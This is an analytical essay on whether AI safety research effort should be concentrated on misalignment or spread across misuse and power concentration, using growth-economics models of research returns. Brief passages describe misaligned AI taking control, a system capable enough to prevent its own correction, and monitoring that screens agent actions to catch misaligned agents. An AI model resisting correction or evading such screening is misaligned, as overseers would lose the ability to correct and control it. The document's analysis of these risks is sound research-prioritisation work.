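# Increasing returns within a research area as a case for concentrating AI safety effort

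## The choice between one route and several

AI safety researchers study several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They have limited people, money and computing power to work on all of them. Some argue for spreading those resources, because a neglected danger may turn out to be the one that matters. Others reply that a given budget achieves more when spent on one danger than when divided among several, because research has start-up costs, results build on one another, and skilled people do better work together. The danger they usually have in mind is AI that pursues goals nobody intended.

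A route is one way in which AI could lead to catastrophe, and a research area is the body of work aimed at blocking it. The first route is misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend and, at the extreme, takes control away from people. Alignment research tries to block this route by training systems to do what people intend and checking whether they do. The second is misuse, which can happen without any such defect, when a system helps a user who wants to make a pathogen or take down a power grid. Research on misuse covers safeguards in the model, security against theft, and defences outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The third is concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to seize control because it no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Work on law and institutions addresses who may command the most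 capable systems and who can stop them. Some people add a fourth route, war between states that race each other to build AI, which research on verification and arms control tries to prevent.

The routes overlap. Protecting a powerful model from theft, for instance, helps against both misuse and a seizure of power. The list of routes also changes over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, revised the previous year's priorities in response to more capable autonomous agents and growing misuse, which largely belong to different routes.

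### Effort and what it yields

Effort here means researchers' time, money and computing power, counted together as one quantity. Counting computing power matters more than it used to. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a planner who divides a laboratory's computing power among safety research, making the system more capable and serving customers, while safety knowledge accumulates. The planner decides how much computing power safety gets. The dispute about routes takes the total effort for safety as fixed and concerns where to put it.

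A returns curve plots the safety an area yields against the effort put into it. Where the curve flattens, the area has diminishing returns, and each unit of effort achieves less than the last, just as a tenth proofreader finds fewer errors than the first. Where it steepens, the area has increasing returns, and each unit achieves more, just as a bridge carries no traffic until its last span is in place. Many activities plausibly have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later, which gives an S-shaped curve. The first people in a new laboratory spend months building equipment, the next arrivals use it to run experiments, and much later arrivals add less because their colleagues have already run the best ones.

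The shape of the returns curve alone can settle how to divide a budget. Suppose two identical areas share 100 units of effort and their results add up. If each area's progress is the square root of its effort, returns diminish and spreading is better, since an even split yields about 14 and putting everything in one area yields 10. If progress is the square of effort, returns increase and concentrating is better, since putting everything in one area yields 10,000 and an even split yields 5,000. Neither result depends on risk aversion or uncertainty.

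A common rule in charitable funding, to look for neglected problems first, depends on diminishing returns. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the effort already made, so an area with ten times the effort gains a tenth as much. Under increasing returns, following the rule can lead people to the wrong area, because a neglected area may be so small that one more researcher accomplishes almost nothing there.

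### The case for balance

The square-root example added the benefits of the two areas as if they were independent. That assumption fits routes to catastrophe poorly, because any one route is enough to cause a catastrophe. If researchers solve alignment and a terrorist group then uses an obedient AI system to start a pandemic, the work on alignment has not prevented the catastrophe.

If three routes each have an independent one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 27 percent. Closing one route completely and leaving the other two unchanged lowers the total to 19 percent, while halving the danger on all three lowers it to about 14 percent. The simplest argument for balance is that even total success on one route leaves the danger from the others in place.

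Areas are complements when progress in one is worth more if the other has also progressed. For example, a smoke alarm is worth more in a house with a way out. Work on separate routes to catastrophe is complementary because surviving misalignment is worth more if people also survive misuse. The strength of the effect depends on how dangerous the other routes are. If there are three routes and two each have a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe, closing the third still helps a good deal. If all three have a 90 percent chance, closing one raises the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, so catastrophe is still almost certain. Shulman, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, made a related point about the value of the long-run future. If that value is the product of many fragile factors, there seems to be a great deal to gain by improving things, but many other factors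 still multiply the result of any one improvement.

In the limiting case, the weakest link, overall safety equals that of the least protected route. A house with three locked doors and an open window is only as secure as the window. People who say that any open route is enough for catastrophe sometimes start from the arithmetic of independent chances and end up making this much stronger claim. In the example with three routes at 10 percent, closing one helped, though less than one might hope. Under a strict weakest link it would not have helped, because two equally weak routes remained. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on how the routes combine.

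Balance between routes is also easily confused with redundancy within one route. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. Every alignment technique may fail under certain conditions, and combining techniques helps only to the extent that those conditions differ. If three techniques each fail one time in five, all three will fail together in fewer than one case in a hundred if their failures are independent, but in one case in five if a shared cause makes them all fail together. Layered techniques protect people as long as one of them holds, whereas a failure on any one route is enough to cause harm. So a person can want many techniques within alignment and still think that nearly everyone should work on alignment.

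### An exchange from 2022

In 2022 the machine-learning safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for diversifying research across the whole field. They drew on the theory of complex systems, which studies systems such as power grids and ecosystems whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts. They allowed that an individual may do best to specialise in the single most promising approach, but argued that a field that does the same fails outright if that approach does not work. They compared such a field to an investor who puts everything into one asset.

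As an example, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that until fairly recently safety researchers had put a very large share of their resources into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, partly because they considered it the more general framework. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, then turned out to be at least as promising, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought that earlier work on it might have served the field far better. Because so little was known about the first very capable systems or when they would arrive, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended a few big bets and many small ones.

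They also made an argument that does not rely on finance. They argued that safety depends on several factors multiplied together: whether a technical solution exists, what it costs to use, whether the leading laboratory has a strong safety culture, and whether somebody else deploys an unsafe system anyway. Working only on the most important factor in effect sets the others to zero, which makes the whole product zero.

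A reader who reported being far more productive in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) than in anything else replied that the comparison with investment was mistaken. Investors will give up some expected profit for a steadier return, but the reader argued that nobody should care about steadiness in AI safety, because the aim is to make catastrophe less likely. People should instead be placed according to their comparative advantage and whether returns in a field are increasing or diminishing. The reader expected returns to increase at first, since research is very hard for someone working alone in a field, and to diminish later. Because safety was so small compared with machine learning as a whole, the reader was unsure when returns would begin to diminish. The reader also suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. Since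 maturity is very hard to reach, it might then be correct to focus all alignment work on the kind of AI most likely to become generally capable.

The reader seems to be right about the comparison with finance. There is one future, and a steadier portfolio has no value of its own if the chance of catastrophe is the same. But this removes only part of the case for diversifying. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread effort even if steadiness has no value, and the reply did not address the argument about multiplying factors. The reader ended up fairly close to Hendrycks and Woodside, agreeing that a varied portfolio was probably good because of what the field would learn from it, but denying that this was obvious.

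Both sides were mostly discussing directions within AI safety, such as which kind of system to study, rather than whether to work on misalignment or misuse. Their reasoning also applies to the choice between routes, but the balance of the arguments changes. Two technical approaches to alignment may be substitutes, where success with either is enough, but success in preventing misalignment doesn't remove the need to prevent misuse, or vice versa.

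### What concentration has to assume

The reader's remarks about returns contain the beginnings of a positive case for concentrating on one route. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

1. Returns within a research area increase.
2. The effort actually available lies in the increasing range.
3. The gain from concentrating exceeds the loss from leaving the other routes thin.
4. The chosen route is a good one.

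Each can fail while the other three hold. The claim that returns increase at all is less secure than it sounds, because people can believe that a field needs many more researchers without believing that its returns increase. Woods and Ace, in a hopeful post about alignment, suggested that one of the field's newcomers might be only a year away from the crucial insight. One commenter objected to the idea that progress in a field tracks the number of people in it. But if the hopeful picture is correct and each newcomer has an independent one percent chance of finding the insight, the first ten people give about a 9.6 percent chance that somebody finds it. The next ten add about 8.6 points, and ten more on top of a hundred add only 3.5. Because these returns diminish, they may be an excellent reason to recruit, but not to recruit for one area at the expense of the rest. Increasing returns have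 to come from researchers helping one another, through tools they share or results they build on.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into systems that follow instructions, are honest, and remain effectively monitored in large numbers. It rejects the idea that a single insight is missing. This work could plausibly have increasing returns if a method that one team builds makes everyone's next experiment easier. But a problem that needs a great deal of effort does not necessarily have increasing returns, since each additional unit of effort may achieve less than the last.

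An S-shaped curve supports concentration only if additional effort, on top of what others already spend, would fall on its steep early part. A funder who arrives after others have paid for the equipment and trained the first cohort may face only the flatter part. If alignment work is useless until mature, the curve stays flat for a long way and then jumps, so putting everyone on alignment helps only if they reach the jump before dangerous systems arrive. There may also be no such jump. Hendrycks's later textbook, in the *Conclusion* to its chapter on complex systems, describes AI safety as a problem that will need continuing effort and changes of strategy, not a puzzle that people can solve once and for all.

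Whether concentration is better depends on how much each approach reduces the danger. In the example of three routes at 10 percent each, closing one route leaves a total of 19 percent. If the same effort, spread evenly, would only bring each route down to 9 percent, the total stays near 25 percent and concentration is clearly better. The two approaches are equal when spread effort brings each route down to about 6.8 percent, a cut of roughly a third. But closing a route completely is a generous assumption. If concentrated effort only halves the danger on its route, the total is 23 percent, and reducing all three routes to 8 percent gives a lower total. Someone who argues for concentration therefore has to show both that concentrated effort achieves a lot and that spread effort achieves very little.

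Choosing a good route is harder under increasing returns than under diminishing ones, and mistakes do more harm. With diminishing returns, a planner who slightly overrates alignment gives it slightly too much, and the other areas still get the early units of effort that do the most good there. With increasing returns, the same error can lead the planner to put the entire budget into the wrong area. The years that safety researchers spent on reinforcement learning are a mild example of this, since much of the field could later move to deep learning. People who concentrate on one route may not get the chance to move if they discover too late that the danger lay on another.

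## Fixed costs, shared tools and thresholds

The simplest source of increasing returns is a fixed cost, meaning the effort an area requires before it yields anything. Suppose it takes 10 units of effort to enter a new research area, for equipment, software and the months newcomers need to learn what the problem is, and that every unit after that produces one unit of progress. Twenty units of effort then produce 10 units of progress, or half a unit of progress per unit of effort, while 40 produce 30, or three quarters of a unit per unit of effort.

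If F is the fixed cost and x the effort, progress is x − F once x exceeds F, and average progress per unit of effort is 1 − F/x, which rises towards one as x grows. A planner who divides a budget X among n such areas incurs the fixed cost n times and gets X − nF. Suppose F is 10. With a budget of 30, one area yields 20, two yield 10 and three yield nothing. With a budget of 300, one area yields 290 and three yield 270. Each extra area uses up 10 units in both cases, which is a third of the small budget but only a thirtieth of the large one. Whether fixed costs favour concentration therefore depends mostly on how large the budget is relative to the fixed cost.

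Once an area's fixed cost is covered, further effort there will usually bring diminishing returns. Suppose progress in each area is the square root of the effort left after the fixed cost F. If n areas share a budget X equally, their total progress is √(nX − n²F), which is largest when n = X/2F. The planner should therefore give each area about twice its fixed cost and open another whenever the budget grows by that amount. With a fixed cost of 10, a budget of 20 supports one area and a budget of 60 supports three. A different curve would give a different multiple, but the pattern of supporting few areas when effort is scarce and more as it grows is fairly general.

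The same model gives the best size for a grant. Eight units achieve nothing. Twelve yield about 0.12 units of progress per unit spent, twenty about 0.16 and forty about 0.14. In effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, the advice for such cases is to fund a project substantially or not at all. Donors should judge the project by its average yield at a sensible size, because at the start the next unit adds nothing. They would estimate how much of the problem the project could solve if things went well, how much effort it would need for a good chance of that, and how likely it would be to succeed. Early-stage investors in companies reason similarly.

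Under this advice, a slightly different opinion of an area can change the best grant to it from 0 to 20 units. Donors also have to coordinate, since ten people with 2 units each can launch one area together but would waste all their money if each chose a different area. The advice is only a rough guide when the value of one project depends on progress in the others, as it does for routes to catastrophe.

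### Average cost, marginal output and thresholds

People use "increasing returns" loosely for three different things. The first is falling average cost, which a fixed cost produces by itself. After entry, each unit achieves as much as the one before, and only the average improves. The second is rising marginal output, which is increasing returns in the strict sense. For example, each laboratory that adopts a common data format makes the format more useful to the others. The third is an all-or-nothing threshold, where effort achieves nothing below a certain level, everything at that level and nothing more beyond it. For example, a campaign to pass a law needs a majority, and votes beyond the majority make no difference to whether it passes.

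The table compares putting a budget into one area with splitting it equally between two. In the fixed-cost column, entry takes 10 units of effort, and each further unit adds the same amount of progress. In the column for rising marginal output, progress is the square of effort divided by 40. In the threshold column, an area yields 20 units of progress once it receives 20 units of effort.

| Total effort | Fixed cost (one area / two) | Rising marginal output (one area / two) | Threshold (one area / two) |
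|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 / 10 | 22.5 / 11.25 | 20 / 0 |
| 40 | 30 / 20 | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 |
| 400 | 390 / 380 | 4,000 / 2,000 | 20 / 40 |

If marginal output rises, splitting the budget halves progress at any scale. If there is a fixed cost, the loss from splitting falls from half to less than 3 percent as the budget grows. If each area has a threshold of 20 units and gains nothing beyond it, a budget of 30 units has to be concentrated, but a budget of 40 should be split. Showing that alignment has a fixed cost of entry, or that it must reach a certain level to be useful, therefore doesn't show that it should get all the effort.

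Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe how a planner can also underestimate the value of adding workers. In their example, a farmer wants to clear a field of lumps of hardened magma, each too heavy for one person but just light enough for two. The first worker moves nothing, and a farmer who expects the same of the next never hires anyone. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make this mistake when they estimate what the next dollar will achieve from what the last one did. A funder could make the same mistake about a new area of AI safety by concluding, because its first two researchers produced little, that a third would be wasted.

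The remedy is to compare groups of different sizes and hire the one that gives the best value. That is easy when the farmer knows that a lump takes two people. It is also fairly easy for a water treatment plant, another of Côté and Steuwer's examples, which gives no clean water until it has been built and then costs a steady amount for each day it runs. They contrast the plant with attempts to end an oppressive custom such as footbinding. People keep to the custom as long as most others do, and nearly all abandon it once enough have. Nobody knows beforehand how many is enough, and past cases are a poor guide because they are few and local conditions differ. Research on AI safety has costs of both kinds, since a laboratory can get a price for equipment but nobody can say what a solution to alignment would cost.

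### Thresholds in unknown places

*Against neglectedness*, an essay about how to choose which problems to work on, calls problems "clustered value problems" if progress on them does comparatively little good until the last piece is in place. Its examples include eliminating an infectious disease, inventing cold fusion, and making AI friendly if any deviation from perfect programming could still produce a disaster. Distributed value problems are at the other end of the spectrum, and each bit of progress on them does some good by itself. The essay argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for clustered problems. People may do the easy parts first, but the hard parts also have to be done, so an hour of work at the beginning is worth as much as an hour at the end.

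That argument is sound if the total amount of work is fixed and people are going to finish it. If a planner does not know how much work is required, or whether anyone will complete it in time, the expected value of x units of effort is the value of a solution multiplied by the probability that the threshold is at or below x. The next unit adds value only if it crosses the threshold, so its expected value depends on how likely the threshold is to be at that point. Expected value therefore rises with effort along a smooth curve instead of in a single step, and the planner's uncertainty determines the curve's shape.

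- If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 50 units, each unit in that range adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and returns there are constant.
- If it most probably lies near 30, and less probably further away on either side, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at 30.
- If the planner does not even know the order of magnitude, so that 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are equally likely, each tenfold increase adds about 33 points. Returns then diminish from the first unit onwards (assuming the uncertainty is equally smooth within each of those ranges).

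These differences can reverse the decision. Say there are two equally valuable problems and a budget of 40. If each threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 50, putting everything into one problem gives a 75 percent chance of solving it, while an even split gives a 25 percent chance on each. Concentrating is better, because the split solves only half a problem on average. If each threshold could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000 in the way just described, putting everything into one problem gives a 53 percent chance of solving it, while an even split gives a 43 percent chance on each. Spreading is then much better, even though both problems are still all-or-nothing.

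People disagree about whether alignment needs some careful engineering or decades of basic science, so even the order of magnitude of the work required seems to be unknown. This uncertainty weakens the support for concentration from the 2022 exchange's suggestion that alignment work may reduce the danger only once it is fully mature.

It is also unclear how clustered the value of alignment work is. The premise about perfect programming is doubtful for systems whose developers can find and correct faults after release, but more plausible for a system capable enough to prevent the correction. The other routes have thresholds as well. If most suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, someone who wants to make a pathogen can buy from one that doesn't, so the last few suppliers may matter more than all the earlier ones. Such thresholds are a reason to avoid token efforts, but they don't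 favour alignment over work on misuse.

### What people have to pay for first

The fixed costs of AI safety research differ in size and in how many routes they serve. One is access to the most capable models, which outsiders cannot always buy. Anthropic (2026) based the research agenda of its in-house institute on the premise that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems, and applied the same reasoning to AI's effects on security, the economy and society. Anthropic builds such systems, so it has an interest in a view that makes its own position look necessary. But if the premise is right, access serves nearly every route. One team can use it to test whether a model deceives its users, and another to test whether the model would help a poisoner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a plan to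 embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Once lawyers have negotiated such an arrangement, adding another line of research should cost much less.

Computing power is less of a fixed cost than people tend to think, because it can be rented by the hour. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, prices an hour on an H100, a chip widely used in AI research, at $2.50 and allows 40 hours for each attempt, which comes to about $100. A threshold appears only if an experiment is uninformative below a certain scale, which does happen. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but help a great deal in large ones. Its hypothetical example is a technique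 that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the computing power 4 times as efficient. If some safety methods behave like this, a group that can afford only small runs would wrongly discard them.

The same chips can be used for research on misalignment or misuse, so owning them doesn't commit anyone to either route. There is also a lot of room to move chips to safety work. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to the company's own figures, reported by Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

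Evaluation is an especially clear example of a fixed cost. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts as a baseline for AI systems, and the experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123 each. If each expert made one attempt, the baseline cost roughly $219,000. Designing the eight tasks also took about 240 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 per attempt, or about $12,000 for six attempts at each of the seven tasks it did not refuse. At that price, testing one model would have cost around $230,000 including the human baseline, and each further model would have added only $12,000.

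Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the developers release. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret so that no model can train on the answers, so another group wanting a similar measurement has to pay for most of it again. The software that runs a model through a set of tasks and records the results is easier to share, and it works equally well for questions about deception or pathogens. The questions, and the experts who know what a dangerous answer looks like, are usually useful for only one route.

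Open interpretability tools are further towards the alignment end. They let researchers read and alter what goes on inside a model, and once someone has written the software, others can copy it for free. Some of the work has to be repeated, because researchers must map the inside of each new model. They want these tools mainly to find hidden aims in a model, but a detector for dangerous biology inside a model uses much the same methods and helps the work on misuse.

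Secure facilities vary most in how many risks they help with. A laboratory licensed to handle pathogens helps only with misuse, whereas a data centre secured against theft also guards against a seizure of power. Large-scale research with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also needs containment. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A small organisation could not easily build such a screening system. Its main purpose is to catch misaligned agents, but it could also stop an agent from acting on a malicious employee's instructions.

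Sharing tools changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that 8 of the 10 units of effort needed to enter an area go into tools that any other area can use, and 2 are specific to that area. With a budget of 30 units and progress proportional to the effort left after entry, one area still yields 20, but two now yield 18 instead of 10. If progress in each area is instead the square root of the effort left for it, one area and two areas each yielded about 4.5 without sharing. With shared tools, two areas yield 6. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that doing two things together takes fewer resources than doing them separately. Shared tools are a reason to pursue several routes in the same organisation, and they weaken the case for choosing one.

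Research on misalignment and research on the technical side of misuse share most of these costs. But research on who may command powerful AI systems depends more on lawyers, officials and historians, and a computing cluster does little to help start it.

### AI research labour and the cost of entry

If AI systems can do much of the research, entering a new area may become far cheaper, which would make more areas worth entering. In the square-root model, a budget of 60 units supports three areas when entry costs 10 units each. If AI labour reduced the entry cost to 2, the same budget would support fifteen. But entry may stay expensive if newcomers also need something other than labour that hasn't become cheaper.

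Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best measurement so far of one part of research work, deciding what to try, by separating it from writing the code. The system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, carries the experiments out. The tasks come from AI research and include preparing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Human experts worked with the same coding system and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

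The costs of these attempts show both effects. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, of which about 1 percent was for the chip. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost 97 percent less, at $282, but about a third of that was for the chip. Computing power's full share was even larger, because much of the rest paid for running the AI systems, which also takes chips.

The saving is real for experiments of this size but may not carry over to large ones. Better experimental judgement lets a researcher reach a result in less time on the same hardware, which Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish from needing less hardware. If a finding appears only in a very large training run, that run must still be paid for, however cheap the labour. Tom's Hardware describes a related dispute about AI research as a whole. Davidson thinks there is a chance that shortages of computing power would not slow AI-driven progress in software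 until a late stage. The research group Epoch AI replies that if labour and computing power are complements, progress stalls when the computing power runs out. For somebody entering a new area, how much hardware limits the work probably depends on the experiment. Studying how a small model responds to a new training method needs little hardware, but checking that the method works on a frontier model needs a lot.

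Anthropic's experiments on automating alignment research illustrate this difference. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on established methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, and Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. It also released the test environment, so others need not build one. But the experiment used small, openly available models, the larger with about 4 billion parameters, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the gains vanished in production. Cheap labour was enough for the early stages, but the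 project still faced the fixed cost of working with a frontier system.

A later trial on a large model went better. Claude Sonnet 5 agents proposed ways to correct faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the best proposal closed 65 percent of the safety gap within 60 hours, while the version it eventually released closed 72 percent. The agents mostly refined methods from the published literature. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 percent of their proposals used a single published technique. This worked because alignment already had a literature, a way to score results and a frontier model to test methods on. A new area may have none of these, and providing them is a large part of what it takes to start work there.

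TasteVal includes a small test of how models perform without a scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, and the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half. The drop is in the expected direction, but four tasks are too few to make it statistically significant. The models usually responded by building their own tests, and the weaker model's tests often predicted the real score poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no structural component new to the literature in any of 540 labelled submissions. The human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than any limit of AI.

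TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to study, which is most of what a founder of a new area does. That choice is hard to automate partly because it is hard to grade. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare 92 pairs of research proposals drafted with AI, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with their verdicts 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An AI system trained to match such verdicts would learn what current safety researchers like, which could be a poor guide to an area few of them have worked in.

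Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent. Soni notes that, according to the company, Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of what it measured. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. The two findings are compatible, since a system can lead a good deal of supervised work without being able to replace the whole process. But Anthropic has already paid for its models, its chips and the platform its agents run on. Its estimates are evidence of how much labour AI can take over once those are in place, but they reveal little about what an outside group would need to start something new.

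For now, AI labour seems to reduce the effort needed to enter a research area most where people can state the problem precisely, measure success quickly and run experiments on modest hardware. Parts of alignment and of misuse research meet those conditions. Work on the concentration of power mostly doesn't, because AI agents have no test set or quick experiment for checking whether a proposed law would stop a group from seizing control.

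## How returns change as a field grows

Once people have done the work needed to enter a research area, two opposing forces affect how much each additional researcher achieves. Past results make new ones easier, because researchers can build on each other's software and proofs. But researchers also do the easy work first and duplicate what their colleagues are doing, so new results take more effort. Economists who study growth have combined these forces in one equation, and most of the evidence about returns to research concerns its two exponents.

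### The equation for new ideas

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified earlier growth models in a way that leads to this equation:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of existing knowledge, dA/dt is the amount people add to it each year, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, each researcher finds more as knowledge accumulates, which economists call standing on shoulders. If φ is negative, each finds less because earlier researchers have taken the easy ideas, much as anglers catch the easiest fish first. Jones explains in a later survey, *Growth and Ideas*, that both effects occur at once and φ is the net effect.

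The exponent λ describes how the rate of new ideas at a given moment depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Jones expects it to be lower because people duplicate one another's work. Copies of one AI system may duplicate even more than people do, and Anthropic's research agents mostly settled on a single technique for sycophancy. People who work near one another may raise λ if they help each other more than they duplicate each other's work.

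The earlier models, the best known of which is Paul Romer's from 1990, in effect set φ to 1. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling that number permanently raises a society's growth rate. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes, however, that the number of people doing research rose enormously over the last century and economic growth did not speed up. Jones instead let φ be less than 1, so that it takes ever more researchers to keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. φ can still be positive, in which case each researcher finds more than before in absolute terms.

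Suppose λ is 0.75 and 100 researchers produce 100 ideas a year. Doubling the number of researchers, L, multiplies output by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, so 200 researchers produce 168 ideas. The second hundred add only 68. They would have produced 100 in an equally promising, empty area if getting started there took no extra time or money. So at any one moment, a λ below 1 is a reason to spread researchers across areas.

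The answer can change over time, because the extra ideas raise A and a larger A helps later researchers. Suppose φ is 0.5, each area starts with a stock of 1, and 100 researchers in an area initially add 0.2 a year. After t years the stock is (1 + 0.1t)² with 100 researchers and about (1 + 0.168t)² with 200. The table shows how much knowledge 200 researchers add, depending on how they are divided across areas.

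| Years | All 200 in one area | 100 in each of two areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 6.00 |
| 30 | 35.5 | 30.0 |

Spreading researchers out is better for nearly eight years, after which concentrating them is better. In the long run, the stock of knowledge grows in proportion to L^(λ/(1−φ)), the same exponent that Jones derives for an economy in steady growth. Here the exponent is 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies knowledge by about 2.8. Returns are increasing when the exponent exceeds 1, which happens whenever λ and φ add up to more than 1. With λ at 0.75, φ has to be above 0.25. If φ is only 0.2, the split team stays ahead indefinitely.

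So an area can have diminishing returns to extra people this year and increasing returns to a team that stays large for a long time. Which matters more for AI safety depends partly on how much time is left. In this example, if dangerous systems arrived after five years, the concentrated team would have produced slightly less than the divided one. The concentrated team overtakes the divided one when knowledge in each of the divided areas has roughly tripled, so faster research would bring that point forward. If AI labour made all research ten times as productive, it would come in about nine months.

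The example also assumes that each area builds on its own knowledge. Jones points out that Taiwan and China both benefit from ideas created throughout the world, so neither country's growth depends especially on the size of its own population. Alignment researchers similarly rely heavily on methods for training and studying neural networks that people elsewhere in machine learning invented. If most of A comes from outside, doubling the researchers in one area barely changes how fast A grows, and the main remaining effect is duplicated work. The compounding supports concentration only to the extent that alignment researchers build on results from alignment, and that those results are of little use to people working on other routes.

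### Falling research productivity

The best-known attempt to measure these effects is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity, so productivity is the percentage growth that each researcher accounts for. Across various industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

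In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this evidence and related work and finds that, in varied domains, a given technological improvement takes more and more research. The science blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up study that looked beyond the United States.

These measurements also suggest that spreading researchers across more products does not fully explain why growth has not sped up. In second-wave models, more researchers mean more product lines, so each line gets no more attention than before. If that were the full explanation, the disappointing return on research would be an argument for concentration. But chip researchers were improving one kind of product, and the percentage gain per researcher still fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

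Nintil objects that the result depends on measuring progress as exponential growth. This matters here because a change of scale can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. If chip density doubles every two years for forty years, it rises about a millionfold. If there are 18 times as many researchers at the end, each accounts for an eighteenth as much percentage growth as at the start, but about 58,000 times as many additional transistors per chip. If chips followed the equation's long-run path, density rose with about the 4.8th power of the number of researchers. Measured by density, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find shows very strong increasing returns.

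Neither scale is obviously right for safety. Suppose each advance in alignment divides the chance of a disastrous failure by ten. The first advance, from 10 percent to 1 percent, reduces the risk by 9 percentage points, and the next by only 0.9. Each added researcher could therefore improve reliability more than the last and still reduce the risk by less. The large increasing returns in chip density would carry over to safety only if people valued each extra unit of reliability as much as the one before.

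Medicines are a useful comparison because analysts can count them without assuming exponential growth. Scannell reports, in an analysis published by the OECD, that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has risen modestly since, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases, where each new drug has fewer eligible patients. These figures cover a whole industry, and stricter testing requirements probably explain some of the fall. Even so, a decline that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that accumulated knowledge makes each further discovery cheaper.

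In a recent paper, Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang reach the opposite conclusion from Bloom and colleagues. They find that a marginal increase in a firm's research now raises its productivity proportionally much more than it used to (quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary, 2025, in *研究開発の収益の上昇*). They also find that firms now spend much more on research relative to their size.

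The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ando and his co-authors measure what research does for the firm that pays for it, and a firm can gain by taking customers from a competitor without the economy gaining as much. They also report that technological rivalry has grown. Returns can also be higher than they were decades ago and still diminish as a firm spends more. For example, if a 10 percent rise in research spending once raised revenue by 1 percent and now raises it by 2 percent, research pays better than before, but revenue still grows much more slowly than spending. The paper does cast doubt on the idea that research productivity falls everywhere and by every measure.

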